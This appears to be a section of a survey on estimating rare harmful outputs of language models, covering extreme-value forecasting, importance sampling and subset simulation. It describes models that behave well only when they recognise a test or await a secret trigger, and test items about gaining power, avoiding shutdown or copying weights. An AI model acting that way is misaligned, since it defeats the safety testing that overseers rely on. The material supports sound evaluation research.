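Researchers have not agreed on a disturbance model for users' requests. The same language model may be used as a programming assistant at one company and a health adviser at another, and people change what they ask as they learn what it can do. Some users try to get harmful outputs on purpose. Developers can draw test queries from past use or a small trial release, but Jones and colleagues point out that this does not account for changes over time. Researchers have therefore used substitutes, including random strings of tokens, questions written by another model, a single fixed prompt, and an assumed share of attackers among the users.

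### Early work on rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the general task as low-probability estimation. The tester must estimate how often a model's output has a given property over a formally specified distribution of inputs, even when such outputs are too rare to show up in random samples. Wu and Hilton used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and gave them random strings, such as tokens from Python code. A "failure" occurred when the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. These failures had probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, which Wu and Hilton measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

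Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the token, gave the best estimates. Another method did not need to find such inputs. It recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) on random inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, as though they were independent, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

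Wu and Hilton illustrate the appeal of this approach with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. No practical search could find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

Wu and Hilton ranked the methods after adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. Before the adjustment, the searches often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the estimates without the adjustment and introduced a form of multilevel splitting that works on the activations. This was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, although its estimates are unbiased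 only if the distribution fitted to the activations is right. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, so a tester who has to prevent a catastrophe might prefer it.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied queries and outputs closer to real use. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would show the harmful behaviour, either from the token probabilities or by sampling many outputs. Like robustness in vehicle tests, this probability shows how close a query came to causing harm, even if every sampled output was harmless.

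The method forecasts the highest such probability among n queries. Let p be a query's probability of producing the behaviour, and define its score as

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, under which the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially:

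ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. About one query in n should exceed the score at which this share is 1/n, so the forecast is

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the top 1% of test queries start at a probability of 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for 100,000. If the top 0.1% started at 10^−4.5 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be only 0.3%. A few unusual queries in the test can therefore change the forecast by a factor of several.

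In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger samples. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The last column shows errors for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

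| Forecast | Queries in the test | Queries in the simulated deployment | Error, extreme-value method | Error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 100 to 1,000 | – | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
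| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

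The last row is the closest to an agent's decisions. It comes from multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power, avoid a shutdown or move its weights elsewhere. The disturbance was the developer's standing instructions to the model, which came in 100,000 versions. The errors are small, probably because many of the probabilities were already large. The average error was 0.19 when none of the tested instructions made the harmful choice more likely than not. Jones and colleagues warn that answers to such questions might not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

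These forecasts have no confidence bounds, and they assume that the rarest queries continue a trend set by ten queries. If some rare type of request works far better than anything in the test, the forecast will be too low. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape mainly by an analogy with how language models improve during training, and by how well it fits their data. They checked forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, though they think forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation than they checked. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

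### A changed copy of the model

Forecasting does not show what the rare failures look like. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to generate examples of them. Its proposal distribution is a copy of the language model with altered weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

The prompt stays fixed, so the only disturbance is the model's random choice of tokens, and the usual importance weights correct for the copy's changed probabilities. After N outputs, the relative variance of the estimate is

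(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of the copy's outputs that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of different failures. As in the highway section, 100 outputs give a relative error of 10% if half of them fail in the right proportions, which makes χ² zero. If χ² is 50, the error is about 100%.

Training therefore has to make failures common without favouring some of them too much. In each round, the copy generates B outputs, and the program adjusts its weights to increase

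J = (1/B) × (sum of S(y) − λR(y) over the outputs y).

S is a score that should rise as the failure becomes more likely. R is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the original's, summed over the whole output. The program raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. After training, it draws fresh outputs for the estimate.

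Without the score S, a batch with no failures would not show how to change the weights. The score does not have to match the failure exactly. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a score based on the delete command alone, since the failure requires that command.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The 319 test events had probabilities as low as about 10^−9, and most required a particular token to appear somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, 95% of the estimates from 128 outputs were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. The next table shows how many outputs it took to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten.

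| Event | Probability | Outputs needed, plain sampling | Outputs needed, changed copy | Cost compared with plain sampling, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50, GPT-2 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 92 million | 1,100 | about 950 times cheaper |
| One token in 10, Gemma-2 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 135 million | 1,400 | – |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, GPT-2 | 1.3 × 10^−6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times cheaper |
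| The same three words in any order, GPT-2 | 3.7 × 10^−6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times cheaper |
| "the", "was" and "and" in that order, GPT-2 | 2.6 × 10^−3 | 1,156 | 96 | about 60 times dearer |

The savings are smaller for combinations of words, partly because these events are less rare. An agent's failures probably resemble the combinations more than the single tokens, since causing serious harm usually takes several steps. Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could check using the model's next-token probabilities. For a single token, those probabilities give an accurate answer without importance sampling, but most failures that matter can't be checked this way. For actually harmful outputs, Yang and colleagues cite a method by Rico Angell and co-authors that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, at probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

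The method can miss a whole kind of failure, as the proposal that produced gusts from only one side did. If the score rewards delete commands, the copy may never learn to destroy data by overwriting it. The importance weights would then look even, but the estimate would be too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights cannot prove that the copy covers failures it has not produced.

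Long tasks may also be a problem, because the weight of an output is a product over all its tokens. If the mean squared weight grows by 1% per token, it grows by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens but by a factor of more than 10^21 over 5,000. The savings held up well between 10 and 50 tokens, but an agent's task can run to thousands of tokens.

### SCARCE

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) uses subset simulation, a relative of multilevel splitting that engineers developed to study rare structural failures. Each step typically keeps the 10% of samples closest to failure, so five steps reach a probability of 1 in 100,000. The method therefore requires a measure of closeness to failure, and there is no obvious way to measure how close an answer is to violating a safety policy.

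SCARCE obtains this measure from Llama Guard, a language model that judges whether answers are safe. It passes each answer through the judge, reads out 4,096 internal numbers, compresses them to 64 and combines those into a single score. (A list of numbers that represents a text in this way is an embedding.) A high score is not the same as a violation, so the method estimates the probability of a high score and then corrects it:

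P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. If 1 answer in 10,000 scores high, precision is 90%, and recall is 30%, the estimated rate is 3 violations in 10,000 answers.

SCARCE's average estimates of the error rate of a program that recognises handwritten digits were close to the 0.40% from Monte Carlo testing, while traditional subset simulation gave 0.96%. Wang and colleagues then applied SCARCE to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 40,000 records from conversations with an automated attacker. SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the results do not show that SCARCE is accurate to 2.6%.

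The result depends heavily on how the method combines the 64 numbers. Wang and colleagues compared six ways of scoring the answers, and the average error ranged from 2.6% to about 4,000%. Precision and recall also have to be measured on the style of attack being tested. When the researchers switched to another style and kept the old values, the error was about 42%. Remeasuring them on the new attacks reduced it to 2.9%.

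Violations in this experiment are rare only because of an assumption about the users. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which is often enough to measure by ordinary counting. Wang and colleagues multiplied the success rate by an assumed share of users who are attackers, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, and treated violations with all other users as negligible. With a success rate of 10%, raising the assumed share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the violation rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and testing the model cannot show which share is right.

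Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the estimate can exceed the true probability. If each step of the chain does not overestimate its own probability on average, then with 95% confidence the final estimate is at most 20 times the true value. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore implies a true probability of at least 1 in 200,000. They call the estimate "a statistically valid upper bound", but the theorem puts no upper limit on the true probability, and someone deciding whether to release an agent needs one.

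### Changing queries and agents that recognise tests

The rule of three works for language-model agents under the same conditions as for cars, however complicated the agents' outputs are. Importance sampling also remains unbiased, and its disturbance model is exact for a fixed prompt. Making the test queries representative is harder.

Some users search for requests that make a model misbehave and share what they find, whereas other drivers rarely search for a manoeuvre that makes a robotaxi crash. Suppose one request in a billion makes an agent leak private data. If someone publishes it and people send it 10,000 times among the next billion requests, the failure rate rises 10,000-fold although the model has not changed. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts would miss this increase. They suggest updating the forecasts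 from live queries during deployment, which would help with gradual changes in use but might be too slow for a request that spreads within hours.

An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton discuss a hypothetical model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behaves well only in training. If an agent did the same in safety tests, any number of runs without a failure would show only how it behaves when it recognises a test. An extreme-value forecast would have the same flaw, because it would extrapolate from probabilities measured while the agent was behaving well.

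Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. Testers would estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on that distribution, defining catastrophe so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident. This estimate would not show how often a catastrophe would happen in use, because real inputs follow a different distribution. Testers searching for failures might also find none if the agent misbehaves only after a signal they cannot reproduce, such as a secret password. Methods that estimate probabilities from internal activations might still work then, as in the hash example, but Wu and Hilton tested theirs only on single-token outputs from models with at most four layers, as did Parulekar and Liu.
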